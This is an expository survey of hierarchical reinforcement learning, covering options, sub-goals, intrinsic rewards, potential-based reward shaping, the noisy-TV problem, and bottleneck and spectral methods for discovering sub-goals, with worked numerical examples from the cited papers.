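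A careless definition of a sub-task can lengthen the robot's route or even keep it from ever reaching the goal. Dietterich considers a case where the robot can also move west, and the sub-task for the second room counts either reaching the goal or leaving the room as success. From most cells a door is closer than the goal, so the robot would go back to the first room. Under the first sub-task it would then leave that room again, and it would go back and forth forever, completing a sub-task each time.

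### Sub-goals as commands

MAXQ separates a sub-task from the wider task as a compromise, to make the sub-task reusable. Dayan and Hinton's earlier feudal system made this separation a rule. Under the rule, called reward hiding, a sub-manager is rewarded for obeying its manager, whether or not the overall task succeeds. Suppose the goal is to the east and a manager mistakenly orders a move west. If the reward depended on the overall result, the sub-manager could learn to go east when told to go west, and the manager would lose a reliable way of moving west when it needed one.

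The commands initially mean nothing to the sub-managers. Each sub-manager receives its command as part of its state and learns which choices earn reward under that command. A manager updates its estimates only if the levels below carried out their orders, so it doesn't credit a command for a result that came from disobeying it.

This training produced skills that the current task didn't need. For example, the system learned to move east between two quarters of the maze, although the route to the goal never required it. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently using the skills it had already learned. The disadvantage is that each sub-manager has to learn to obey every command it might receive, including useless ones.

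A sub-manager that receives its command as an input is an early form of goal-conditioned policy, a single policy that takes a goal as an extra input and acts to reach it. Such a policy can serve a whole range of goals, whereas the hallway options needed a separate policy for each hallway. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used one to control a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". At regular intervals, a higher-level policy outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a desired change in the positions of the ant's body and joints. The lower-level policy moves the joints and receives a reward at every step:

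$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

This reward is minus the distance between where the ant is after the step and where it should be. For example, suppose we consider only the ant's position on the floor, and it starts at (0, 0) with the goal (3, 4). If its first step takes it to (1, 0), the remaining distance is √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, so the reward is −4.47. The goal is measured from the ant's current position, so it then becomes (2, 4) and the target stays in the same place. The higher-level policy learns from the total task reward between one goal it sets and the next.

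The stopping values of the 1999 paper give the agent nothing to learn from until it reaches a stopping state. With the distance reward, the agent can tell good moves from bad ones immediately, which Nachum and colleagues consider a major advantage. The lower level could start learning before it could reach any goal and before the task reward was useful. In a few million steps of experience, their system learned to reach a target by pushing a block aside or using one as a bridge. They compare the ant's current position directly with the target position, while other systems pass the goal as a learned vector.

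The lower level's reward contains no task reward. If something harmful lies on the way to a goal, the lower level gets as much reward for going through it as for taking a harmless route of the same length. The reward also uses straight-line distance, which doesn't account for walls. When the target is just behind a wall, the ant can get more reward over a short interval by pressing against the wall than by starting a detour that first takes it further away. The higher level has to learn to avoid such goals, for instance by first setting one at the end of the wall.

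### Hand-made sub-goals and options that call other options

*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game, became a well-known test of these ideas because it gives so little reward. In the first room, the player has to climb down ladders, get past a skull and fetch a key, which earns 100 points. Taking the key to a door earns another 300. The player must make a long sequence of correct moves before earning any points, and the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard deep reinforcement learning system of the time, scored 0.

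Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a two-level system called h-DQN. Its upper network, the "meta-controller", selects an object on the screen, such as a ladder, the key or a door. Its lower network, the "controller", chooses joystick moves until the character reaches that object or the episode ends. A separate component, the "critic", checks whether the character has arrived and rewards the controller if it has. The meta-controller learns only from the game's points.

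The researchers defined the sub-goals by writing a custom object detector to supply candidates and counting reaching an object as success. They first trained the controller for about 2.3 million steps on objects that the meta-controller picked at random, then trained both networks together for another 2 million. The agent mastered easier targets first, such as the middle ladder, and the meta-controller chose the key more often over time. By the end of training, the agent was regularly fetching the key and opening the door, scoring about 400 points per episode.

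This result shows that an agent with suitable sub-goals can learn from very sparse rewards, but not that it can find those sub-goals itself. Kulkarni and colleagues said that to complete the whole game, their system would need a way to discover objects automatically, a short-term memory, and the ability to end an option before it reaches its goal.

Ten years later, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) returned to the game with a system called AgentOWL, described in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*. AgentOWL receives a list of goals, such as touching a particular platform or the key, and learns an option for each in turn. An option's policy can choose either a primitive action or any option learned earlier, so the hierarchy can have many levels. The system also learns a model that predicts which goals will hold after an option ends, and uses it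 to try out sequences of options before acting. If its existing options aren't good enough for a new goal, a language model picks a goal the agent can already reach that might be a useful first stage. AgentOWL then adds an option that starts from there.

The researchers tested AgentOWL on selected rooms of three Atari games and on a simulated robot arm that stacks blocks. They counted an option as mastered when it reached its goal in more than half of its last 100 attempts. AgentOWL mastered more options than the systems they compared it with, although some of those systems were ahead early in training.

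Another experiment started with an agent trained on *Montezuma's Revenge*, kept its model of what the options do, and reset all the option policies to random. The agent was then trained only to touch the key. The options for reaching places on the way to the key improved greatly, while those for places elsewhere remained poor. The goal of reaching the key determined which lower-level options the agent practiced, but success for each option still meant reaching its own place.

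The researchers again provided the goals. For the Atari games, they listed the objects in the selected rooms and ordered them by difficulty. For the blocks, a language model wrote the list. Piriyakulkij and colleagues warn that AgentOWL can fail at a hard goal if it hasn't first learned the easier ones that lead to it, though it still did better than the alternatives when they shuffled the order. AgentOWL also receives a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw screen.

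### A means for the agent, an objective for the component

In h-DQN, reaching a ladder earns no points. The meta-controller learns to select the ladder because it leads to the key, but the controller is rewarded for reaching the ladder whether or not the agent ever gets the key. An outcome can be a means for the whole agent and the sole objective of the component trained to reach it. In AgentOWL, the same outcome can have both roles at different times. Touching a platform is the final goal when the agent first learns the option for it, and a step on a longer route when the option for the key calls that option.

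MAXQ keeps two sets of values for each sub-task. The agent uses the first set, which includes the pseudo-reward, to choose actions within the sub-task. The second set leaves out the pseudo-reward and estimates how much task reward those actions will earn. The parent task uses this set to decide whether to call the sub-task. Dietterich kept the two sets separate because the pseudo-rewards would otherwise "contaminate" the values at higher levels, and the agent would learn to solve a different problem from the one it was given.

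In the puddle example, suppose the agent has an option that learned to reach the hallway while ignoring the puddle's penalty, and the hallway is worth 1 to the overall task. An accurate option model includes the penalty of 0.45, so the agent correctly values the option at 0.21, and its policy over options can select any better alternative instead. But that policy cannot make the option take the dry route, which would be worth 0.43. To get that value, the agent must have another option that takes the dry route, follow the route using primitive actions, or retrain the original option with a different reward.

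An option can reach a doorway only by accident. Suppose a room has a floor that doesn't slip and a single doorway in its right-hand wall. A programmer writes an option that always moves right and ends when the robot reaches the wall or enters the doorway. The robot ends up in the doorway if it starts in the same row, and at the wall otherwise. The option's policy has no objective, and no reward has trained it.

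The doorway may still be a sub-goal, since the term here covers any outcome that an option is trained *or selected* to bring about. Once the agent has learned where the option leads, the policy over options may select it when the agent is in the doorway's row, to get to the next room. The doorway is then a sub-goal because the agent uses it as a means, even though it isn't the option's objective. It isn't a sub-goal if the agent selects the option at random and happens to end up in the doorway.

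To tell this hand-written option apart from one trained to reach the doorway, we can move the doorway up one row. At first, both options may take the robot to the old position. With more experience, the agent learns to select the hand-written option from the new row instead of the old one, but the option itself still moves right. If training continues and the stopping value moves with the doorway, the trained option's policy changes until it leads to the new position. If the designer has frozen the trained option, it will still head for the old position, and we would need to know how it was made to tell the two apart.

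An option can have the doorway as a sub-goal before it reaches the doorway reliably. At the start of training, an option with a stopping value of 1 at the doorway may move at random and first arrive there by accident. But that arrival raises the estimate for the robot's last move from 0 to 0.09, which makes the option's policy more likely to repeat that move.

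## How intrinsic rewards shape the sub-goals an agent pursues

A stopping value of 1 at a doorway trains an option to reach the doorway, but it doesn't make the agent choose that option. In the systems described so far, the agent chose options because they led to task reward, or practised them because researchers made it. Intrinsic reward can also direct these choices. The agent generates this reward itself, for example when it enters an unfamiliar place or gets better at predicting something. The main way to use it, described in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022), is to train the agent on a weighted sum of intrinsic reward and task reward.

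Barto and Şimşek (2005), in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, distinguish intrinsic reward from sub-goal reward by its effect on behaviour. A sub-goal reward trains an option's policy but doesn't directly influence what the agent does, whereas an intrinsic reward changes where the agent goes because it enters the values the agent uses to choose. Aubret and colleagues use the terms differently, treating the reward that a manager gives its worker as a form of intrinsic motivation.

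Intrinsic reward also differs from learned value. In the four rooms, the cell beside the charger has a value of 0.9 only because the charger gives a reward. If the designer removed the charger, further learning would bring that value down to 0. Psychologists call a reward that depends on such learning "secondary". Clark Hull's drive theory implied that curiosity was secondary and that animals explored because exploring had led to food or safety before, but the evidence went against this. Children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned such a link. A secondary reward also loses its effect unless a primary reward, such as food, keeps following it, whereas the appeal of exploring lasts. Researchers therefore usually build intrinsic reward into an agent from the start, and the agent learns to predict it like any other reward.

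### A difference of degree

An animal's brain produces all of its reward signals, including the one for food. For this reason, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective*, reject the idea that task reward comes from outside the agent and intrinsic reward from inside. They instead divide the learner's environment into an external part, such as the room, and an internal part, which includes the machinery that computes reward. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, add that both kinds of reward depend on both parts. The reward for eating depends on the food and on how hungry the animal is, and a reward for curiosity depends on outside events and on the animal's ability to predict them.

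Singh, Lewis and colleagues conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ in degree. A reward is extrinsic when the behaviour it rewards contributes fairly directly to evolutionary success, and intrinsic when the connection is more remote. Sex is more closely connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it.

Researchers distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward in different ways. For Barto and Şimşek, extrinsic reward is specific to one problem, while intrinsic reward helps an agent learn to solve many. Aubret and colleagues follow Oudeyer and Kaplan, who define a reward as intrinsic if it depends on comparing information, regardless of what that information means. Under this definition, hunger is extrinsic even though it is internal. But a reward for staying fed could help with many problems, which would make it intrinsic by Barto and Şimşek's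 criterion. In practice, the same program may compute both rewards for an artificial agent, but the designer judges the agent only by the task reward.

### The playroom

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004) combined intrinsic reward with options in a simulated playroom containing a light switch, a ball, a bell, a toy monkey and two blocks. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker. When its eye and hand are both on an object, it can use the object, for example by flicking the switch or kicking the ball towards the marker. Pressing the blue block turns music on and pressing the red one turns it off, but both blocks look grey in the dark. The bell rings when the ball hits it. The monkey cries out if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on.

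The researchers built in a rule that changes in light and sound are "salient" events, but they did not list any options. The agent begins by acting at random. The first time a salient event occurs, such as the light coming on, the agent creates an option for it. The option ends when, and only when, that event occurs. Its initiation set starts with the state just before the event and grows to include states that lead into the set. From then on, intra-option learning updates the policies and models of all the options at every step, whatever the agent is doing.

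Each time a salient event occurs, the agent also receives an intrinsic reward:

$$r = \tau\,[1 - P]$$

Here $P$ is the option model's entry for the state that has just followed, and τ sets the size of the reward. When the light first comes on, the model predicts nothing, so $P$ is 0 and the reward is τ. If flicking the switch always works, $P$ rises with practice and the reward shrinks. (Option models discount, so with γ at 0.9 a perfectly predicted one-step event has a $P$ of 0.9 and still gives a reward of 0.1τ.)

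The intrinsic reward changes only the top-level values, which the agent uses to choose its next action or option. The agent learns the options themselves from the task reward and a stopping value for each option's event, much as in the 1999 framework. The salience rule therefore determines which events become sub-goals, and the intrinsic reward determines how much the agent pursues each one.

The agent learned the easiest skills first. It turned the light on and off many times while the reward for doing so fell, then moved on to harder events. It kept using the switch after the reward had shrunk because it needed light to find the blue block and darkness to make the monkey cry out. Once it had the simpler skills, it learned the harder ones relatively quickly. The researchers confirmed from the learned policies that the complex options were hierarchical.

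Making the monkey cry out takes 14 actions: three to turn the light on, three to find and press the blue block, three to turn the light off, and five to ring the bell. An agent that already has options for these four results needs only four choices. Singh, Barto and Chentanez gave a task reward only for the monkey's cry, and compared an agent that learned from that reward alone with one that also used intrinsic reward to build skills. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the second agent learned the task much faster.

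### Rewarding improvement instead of surprise

The second agent had both options and an intrinsic reward, so the comparison could not show which one helped. Barto and Şimşek separated the two effects by adding a third agent, which learned the same kind of options but received no intrinsic reward. The benefit came from the options. Adding the 2004 reward did not improve performance on the monkey task, and giving it a large weight slowed learning.

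The agent kept valuing certain actions highly long after the intrinsic reward for them had disappeared, an early example of a sub-goal persisting after it stopped being useful. The reward also had little effect on values far from the salient event, so it gave the agent little guidance there.

Barto and Şimşek therefore tried rewarding the agent for improving its options:

$$r_t = \sum_o \sum_{s \in \mathcal{I}_o,\; s' \in \mathcal{G}_o} \big[P_t(s' \mid s,o) - P_{t-1}(s' \mid s,o)\big]$$

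The sums cover every option, every state where the option can start, and every state that counts as reaching its sub-goal. An entry $P$ grows when the option becomes faster or more reliable. If learning raises the light option's entry from 0.5 to 0.6 for one starting state, that change contributes 0.1. Once the option stops improving, it contributes nothing, even if its result is still hard to predict.

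Barto and Şimşek tested both rewards in a simpler playroom, where turning on the music was the only salient event and the monkey's cry again gave the task reward. The 2004 reward helped only slightly, and less as its weight increased. The new reward helped early in learning but later distracted the agent, because the agent was still receiving reward for changes in its option model. They argue that one task is a poor test of intrinsic reward, which is meant to build skills for many future tasks. The objection is reasonable, but these experiments don't show that the new reward would help across many tasks.

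### Searching for the best reward

In both playrooms, the researchers wrote the formula for intrinsic reward by hand. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked instead which reward function would make a particular learner most successful. They answer with a search:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h}\big[F(h)\big]$$

For each candidate reward function $r$, the learner starts from scratch in an environment $E$ drawn at random from a set of environments. It learns from $r$ for a lifetime, which produces a history $h$. A separate fitness function $F$ scores that history, for example by counting meals. The best reward function, $r^*$, has the highest average score.

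The agent therefore learns values that suit its own environment during its lifetime, such as values that lead it to the food, while the search across lifetimes finds a reward function that helps in all the environments. One candidate rewards the agent for whatever raises fitness. Because the search includes this candidate, the best reward function can't produce lower average fitness than this one, and may produce higher.

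Singh, Lewis and colleagues tested this on a 6-by-6 grid with boxes of food in two of its four corners. The two corners differ from one environment to the next. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat at once or the food escapes. After that step the box is open, and it closes with probability 0.1 at each step. Every meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness.

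The agent learned by Q-learning. The researchers evaluated 54,000 reward functions that depended on whether the agent was hungry and whether each box was open. In the constant condition, a lifetime lasted 10,000 steps and food was always available. In the step condition, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. The table compares the best reward function with the best one based only on eating.

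| Agent's situation | Constant: best | Constant: eating only | Step: best | Step: eating only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Has just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
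| Hungry, one box open, other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In both conditions, the best reward function led to more meals than the best one based on eating. It favoured opening boxes, although this adds nothing to fitness. In the constant condition, a hungry agent received a positive reward for opening one. In the step condition, it received a smaller penalty than in any other hungry state. The agent therefore practised finding and opening boxes during the 10,000 steps without food, and could start eating as soon as food appeared.

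An agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close, which takes ten steps on average. With the best reward function, the agent instead ran back and forth between the boxes, which usually takes less time. Opening boxes was a useful sub-goal only within a narrow range of rewards. With some other reward functions, the agent kept both boxes open even more often but didn't take the time to eat.

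The range was similarly narrow for thirst in the 2009 paper. In that experiment, only eating raised fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Every reward function that outperformed the best eating-based one penalised thirst, and the ideal penalty was about 0.04. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, the agent drank often but ate less.

### Why a limited learner needs other rewards

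A reward given only for eating would eventually lead an agent to the best policy if the agent could learn for long enough, knew its state accurately, and used a learning method that converges. The agents in the boxes experiment usually died before reaching that policy. Their fitness also included what happened while they were still learning, so a reward that sped up learning could increase it.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues also studied a limitation that more time would not remove. They simulated a bird that searches for worms at the ends of three corridors and can see a worm only when it is on the same square. After the bird eats a worm, a new one appears at one of the other two ends. The bird doesn't remember which ends it has checked. It learns a model that treats its current observation as a full description of the state, and this model predicts food where the bird found it before.

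Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average, because it usually got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing things the bird had not done recently. A bird with this reward function ate about 409 worms because, although its model was still wrong, the reward made it keep checking the corridors systematically.

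A better reward can thus compensate for a particular weakness in a learner, so the best reward may change if the learner improves. Both experiments used tiny worlds, and the researchers chose which features a reward could depend on. Evaluating thousands of reward functions one by one would be impractical for larger problems.

### Learning the reward function

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced this search with gradient-based training. A neural network takes the agent's entire history as input and outputs an intrinsic reward at every step. In each lifetime, an agent starts with a random policy and a new task, and learns only from this intrinsic reward. After a few of the agent's updates, the method calculates how a small change in the reward network would have changed the agent's policy and therefore the task reward. It then adjusts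 the network to increase the total task reward over the lifetime. Calculating this effect through thousands of updates would be infeasible, so a second network estimates the remaining task reward.

In one test, the agent had to find an invisible goal that stayed in the same place for 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to return there without exploring further. A standard bonus for rarely visited states kept encouraging exploration even after the agent found the goal. The researchers had not programmed the network to reward novelty; it learned to do so because exploring helped the agent find the goal.

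The test that comes closest to creating a sub-goal required the agent to collect a key before it could open any of three boxes. Collecting the key gave no task reward, and an agent trained on the task reward alone never learned to open a box. Agents trained with the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy, because the reward network had learned over many lifetimes that opening a box requires the key.

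Zheng and colleagues describe such a reward as knowledge of *what* to do, whereas a policy contains knowledge of *how* to do it. They tested the difference by swapping the agent's left and right actions, and its up and down actions. The learned reward still trained new agents well, because it depends on changes in the state, not on the actions that cause them. Two methods that transfer a policy performed poorly after the swap. The learned reward also worked when the new agents could move diagonally or used a different learning algorithm. But one of the policy-transfer methods, RL², did better than the learned reward when nothing had changed, since its agents did not have to start from a random policy.

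All of these results come from small grid worlds. The intrinsic rewards were also learned from the task reward, which trained the network over many lifetimes. The key became rewarding because it had helped earlier agents earn task reward, so the designer indirectly specified this sub-goal by choosing the tasks.

### Bonuses that leave the task unchanged

An added reward can change which policy is best. Sometimes that is the intention, as with the bird, but a designer may only want the agent to learn the original task faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add reward without this side effect. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

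$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, we can add up the discounted extra rewards along any path of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The sum telescopes because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the episode ends in a state with potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true in the limit for a path that never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This amount depends only on the agent's starting state, so it changes the return of every policy equally and does not affect which policy is best.

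For example, suppose a hallway has a potential of 1, every other cell has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.9. The robot receives 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 when it enters the hallway and 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 when it leaves. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.9, which cancels the reward for entering.

Suppose the designer instead gives a fixed bonus of 0.9 for every entry and no penalty for leaving. On a floor that doesn't slip, a robot beside the hallway can step in and out forever, collecting a bonus on every second step for a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.74. Passing through once and going on to the charger is worth less than 1.9, so stepping in and out is optimal. A smaller bonus doesn't reliably solve the problem. With a bonus of 0.1, stepping in and out is worth 0.53, and going on to the charger is better only if the robot gets the charger's reward within eight steps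 of entering the hallway.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Potentials can also encode a sequence of sub-goals. Ng and colleagues used a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. The state records how many flags the agent has, and the potential rises with each one. If the designer estimates that going directly to the goal takes 40 steps, each flag raises the potential by 8. Revisiting a flag doesn't raise the count, so the agent can't collect the same increase again.

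Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any added reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy look optimal in some environments. The only exception is an addition that rescales the original reward. A fixed bonus makes the hallway worth visiting for its own sake, whereas a potential only helps the agent discover that the hallway leads somewhere useful.

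This guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial value estimates. Singh, Lewis and colleagues note that the effect of these estimates disappears with further learning. The effect of a shaping reward for opening boxes might therefore disappear before any food appeared, and no shaping reward could permanently correct the bird's behaviour. Preserving the optimal policy is useful if the agent will eventually find it, but the bird never would, so it needed a reward with a lasting effect.

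### The noisy-TV problem

Many intrinsic rewards are based on prediction error, on the assumption that an agent predicts badly where it still has something to learn. This assumption fails when part of the environment is random. An agent in front of a television showing static can never predict the next image, so it may keep receiving intrinsic reward for watching. If the agent has an option that leads to the television, it will learn a policy over options that selects that option, and reaching the television becomes a sub-goal.

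In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) describe the problem as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty. More experience can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment. The noise may be present all the time, or the agent may trigger it, for example by pressing a button on a remote control.

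The 2004 playroom reward has the same weakness. Suppose a button lights one of four lamps at random, and the agent's state includes which lamp is lit. With γ at 0.9, the model's entry for each lamp can't exceed 0.9/4 = 0.225. Even after long practice, each press gives a reward of about 0.78τ, compared with 0.1τ for a reliable switch. Barto and Şimşek's reward would average about zero for this button once the model stopped improving.

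In the early 1990s, as Barto and colleagues recount, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for improving its predictions rather than for making correct ones. Learning Progress Monitoring, a method by Hou and colleagues, is a recent version of this idea for neural networks. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates the error the first would have made before its latest update. The intrinsic reward is this earlier error minus the current one, both on a logarithmic scale. If the log error on a learnable event falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the reward is 0.5. The log error on static stays the same on average, so the reward is about 0.

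The researchers compared this method with six others in a version of the MountainCar control problem, where one action could replace the agent's observation with random numbers. Without noise, their agent covered 76.5% of the state space, which was less than four of the other methods covered. With noise, it covered 67.0%, more than any other method. Noise reduced coverage from 90.9% to 12.8% for a method that measures prediction error only for features the agent can control. The pattern was similar in a three-room maze, where the researchers' method did best with noise and slightly worse than one other method without it. A method that resists noise can therefore perform somewhat worse when there is none.

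Their agent also scored points in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while the methods they compared it with needed at least 40 million to reach similar scores. These agents chose single actions, not options, so the results show how well the method explores and are only indirect evidence about sub-goals.

Several papers propose other remedies. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) rewards cumulative improvement in prediction and tests the idea in a grid where half the cells show random pixels. *CIG* (2026) uses an ensemble of models to measure how much the agent has learned, with a separate estimate of the noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) bases its reward on learned representations of how states follow one another in time, and its agent covered an entire 256-by-256 grid despite a noisy region. Another approach measures surprise only in features that the agent can predict,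 but *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes learning features that reliably exclude noise as an open problem. It also notes that rewards for novelty have the same fault, because a noisy region keeps producing observations the agent has never seen.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) proved in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that the problem can persist even after the agent has learned everything about the noise. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine and keeping a display that shows random digits and colours. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank afterwards. The agent already knows the exact probabilities for the display, so watching it teaches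 nothing.

Under a standard reward for surprise, the optimal policy for every discount factor below 1 is to skip the inspection and watch the display. Either choice gives two bits of surprise on the first step. After that, the active display gives one more bit each time it changes, and the blank one gives none. A reward for rarely seen observations has the same flaw when the agent maximises its total over 64 steps or more. The rewards themselves are at fault, because even an agent that maximised them perfectly would ignore the only useful information.

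Rewards for information gain, which measure how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about its environment, favour the inspection at every discount below 1. Viteri and colleagues also proved more generally that if there are finitely many possible environments and the agent initially gives each one a nonzero probability, the undiscounted total of this reward increases with every strict improvement in exploration. Two other rewards for changes in belief can favour learning less. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. Information gain favours learning all four, but the other two rewards favour learning three because they give more total reward for several small changes than for one large change.

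## Which states make good sub-goals

An agent in the four rooms can learn to reach a hallway once a designer has named it as a sub-goal. Option discovery is the problem of constructing useful options without a designer naming the sub-goals. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, reduce this problem to choosing sub-goals, because standard methods can train an option once the agent can test whether its sub-goal has been achieved.

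Abel sets three standards for any abstraction: it should leave near-optimal behaviour possible, be efficient to construct, and shorten planning or learning. We can't use these standards to choose sub-goals in the four rooms until we decide what the agent will use its options for.

### Planning, exploring and reusing

Suppose the agent has a map, knows where the goal is, and only needs to plan quickly. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) looked for the options that would let a planner finish in the fewest sweeps of an 11-by-11 four-room grid. They tried every possible set of up to four "point options", which each start in one state and end in one state. The best options for this purpose started near the hallways and led straight to the goal, where they ended.

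An agent that doesn't yet know where the rewards are needs to reach places where random steps would rarely take it. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) studies a way of choosing options that do this. In the four rooms, the first two options this method chooses take the agent to diagonally opposite corners, about as far from the hallways as it can get.

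If the agent will face many tasks, a good sub-goal is one that many of them share. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, assumed that any cell in a grid of rooms could be the start and any other cell the goal. The doorways were then the best sub-goals, because every route between rooms passes through one.

Sub-goals that don't suit the task can be worse than none. Solway and colleagues gave one simulated agent subroutines for reaching doorways, another subroutines for reaching corners, and a third only single-step actions. The doorway agent found the shortest path much sooner than the single-step agent, and the corner agent took much longer than either.

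Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, analysed the same risk mathematically. They measured regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects while learning than the best policy would collect in the same time. Their upper limit on regret grows with the number of options, the number of states where options can start or end, and the time needed to travel between the two states furthest apart. A few long options with few stopping places can therefore reduce regret, and they prove that the reduction is large in some simple cases. Options that force the agent into detours increase the travel time and can cancel the benefit.

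### Bottlenecks

Many discovery rules look for bottlenecks, states that an agent must pass through to get from one well-connected region to another. We can compare several of these rules on a graph of seven states. States A, B and C all connect to one another, and so do E, F and G. State D connects only to C and E, so it is the only way between the two groups.

The oldest of these rules, which McGovern and Barto proposed in 2001, selects states that are common on successful runs but not on failed ones. Suppose an agent starts at A and has five moves to reach G. Two runs succeed, A-C-D-E-G and A-B-C-D-E-G, and two fail, A-B-A-C-B-C and A-C-B-A-B-C. State C is on all four runs, so it doesn't distinguish successes from failures. D and E are on both successful runs and neither failed one, so the rule selects them. But the agent has to reach the goal a few times before it can use this rule, and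 in tasks with rare rewards that may be the hardest part.

Other rules use only the graph. Menache and colleagues treated it as a network of pipes and looked for the narrowest place to cut it. If each link can carry one unit, only one unit can flow from A to G, because all flow must pass along C–D and D–E. Cutting either of those links separates the two regions, whereas isolating A takes two cuts.

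Şimşek and Barto used betweenness, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest path between two others. Of the 15 pairs of states that don't include D, nine have one state on each side of D, so the shortest path between them crosses it.

| State | Neighbours | Share of visits in a long random walk | Pairs whose shortest path crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F, G | 2 | 12.5% | 0 of 15 |
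| C, E | 3 | 18.75% | 8 of 15 |
| D | 2 | 12.5% | 9 of 15 |

Counting visits during random wandering would rank C and E highest, and D no higher than A. Betweenness ranks D first because it counts paths toward a goal. The lecture slides *Temporal Abstraction in RL* list other rules, such as choosing states where the reward rises steeply or where a particular variable changes value.

Bottleneck rules are heuristics, but in the four rooms they come close to the best choice. When Jinnai and colleagues started options at the states with the highest betweenness, planning was nearly as fast as with the optimal options, especially when there were only a few options. They reported the best subset of these options for each size, which favours the heuristic slightly. But an open field has no bottleneck, and the graph doesn't show which side of a doorway is worth visiting.

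### Spectral methods

Spectral methods use the whole layout of the graph to find directions in which an agent can travel a long way. A corridor of four states in a row is enough to show how. Its Laplacian is a matrix with each state's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 wherever two states are adjacent:

$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 2 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

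An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers, one per state, that $L$ only rescales; the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. For any list of unit length, adding up the squared differences between neighbouring states gives a measure of how abruptly the numbers change, and for an eigenvector this sum equals the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every state the same number, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The second-smallest is about 0.59, with the eigenvector

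$$e \approx (0.65,\ 0.27,\ -0.27,\ -0.65)$$

Only the constant list changes more gradually than this one, which has its highest and lowest values at the two ends of the corridor.

To turn the list into an option, the method rewards the agent for increases in it:

$$r(s,s') = e(s') - e(s)$$

An agent moving from the right-hand end to the left-hand end earns successive rewards of 0.38, 0.54 and 0.38. At the left-hand end, no move earns a positive reward, so the option terminates there. Machado and colleagues call such an option an eigenoption. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, and reversing the sign gives a second eigenoption that runs to the right-hand end.

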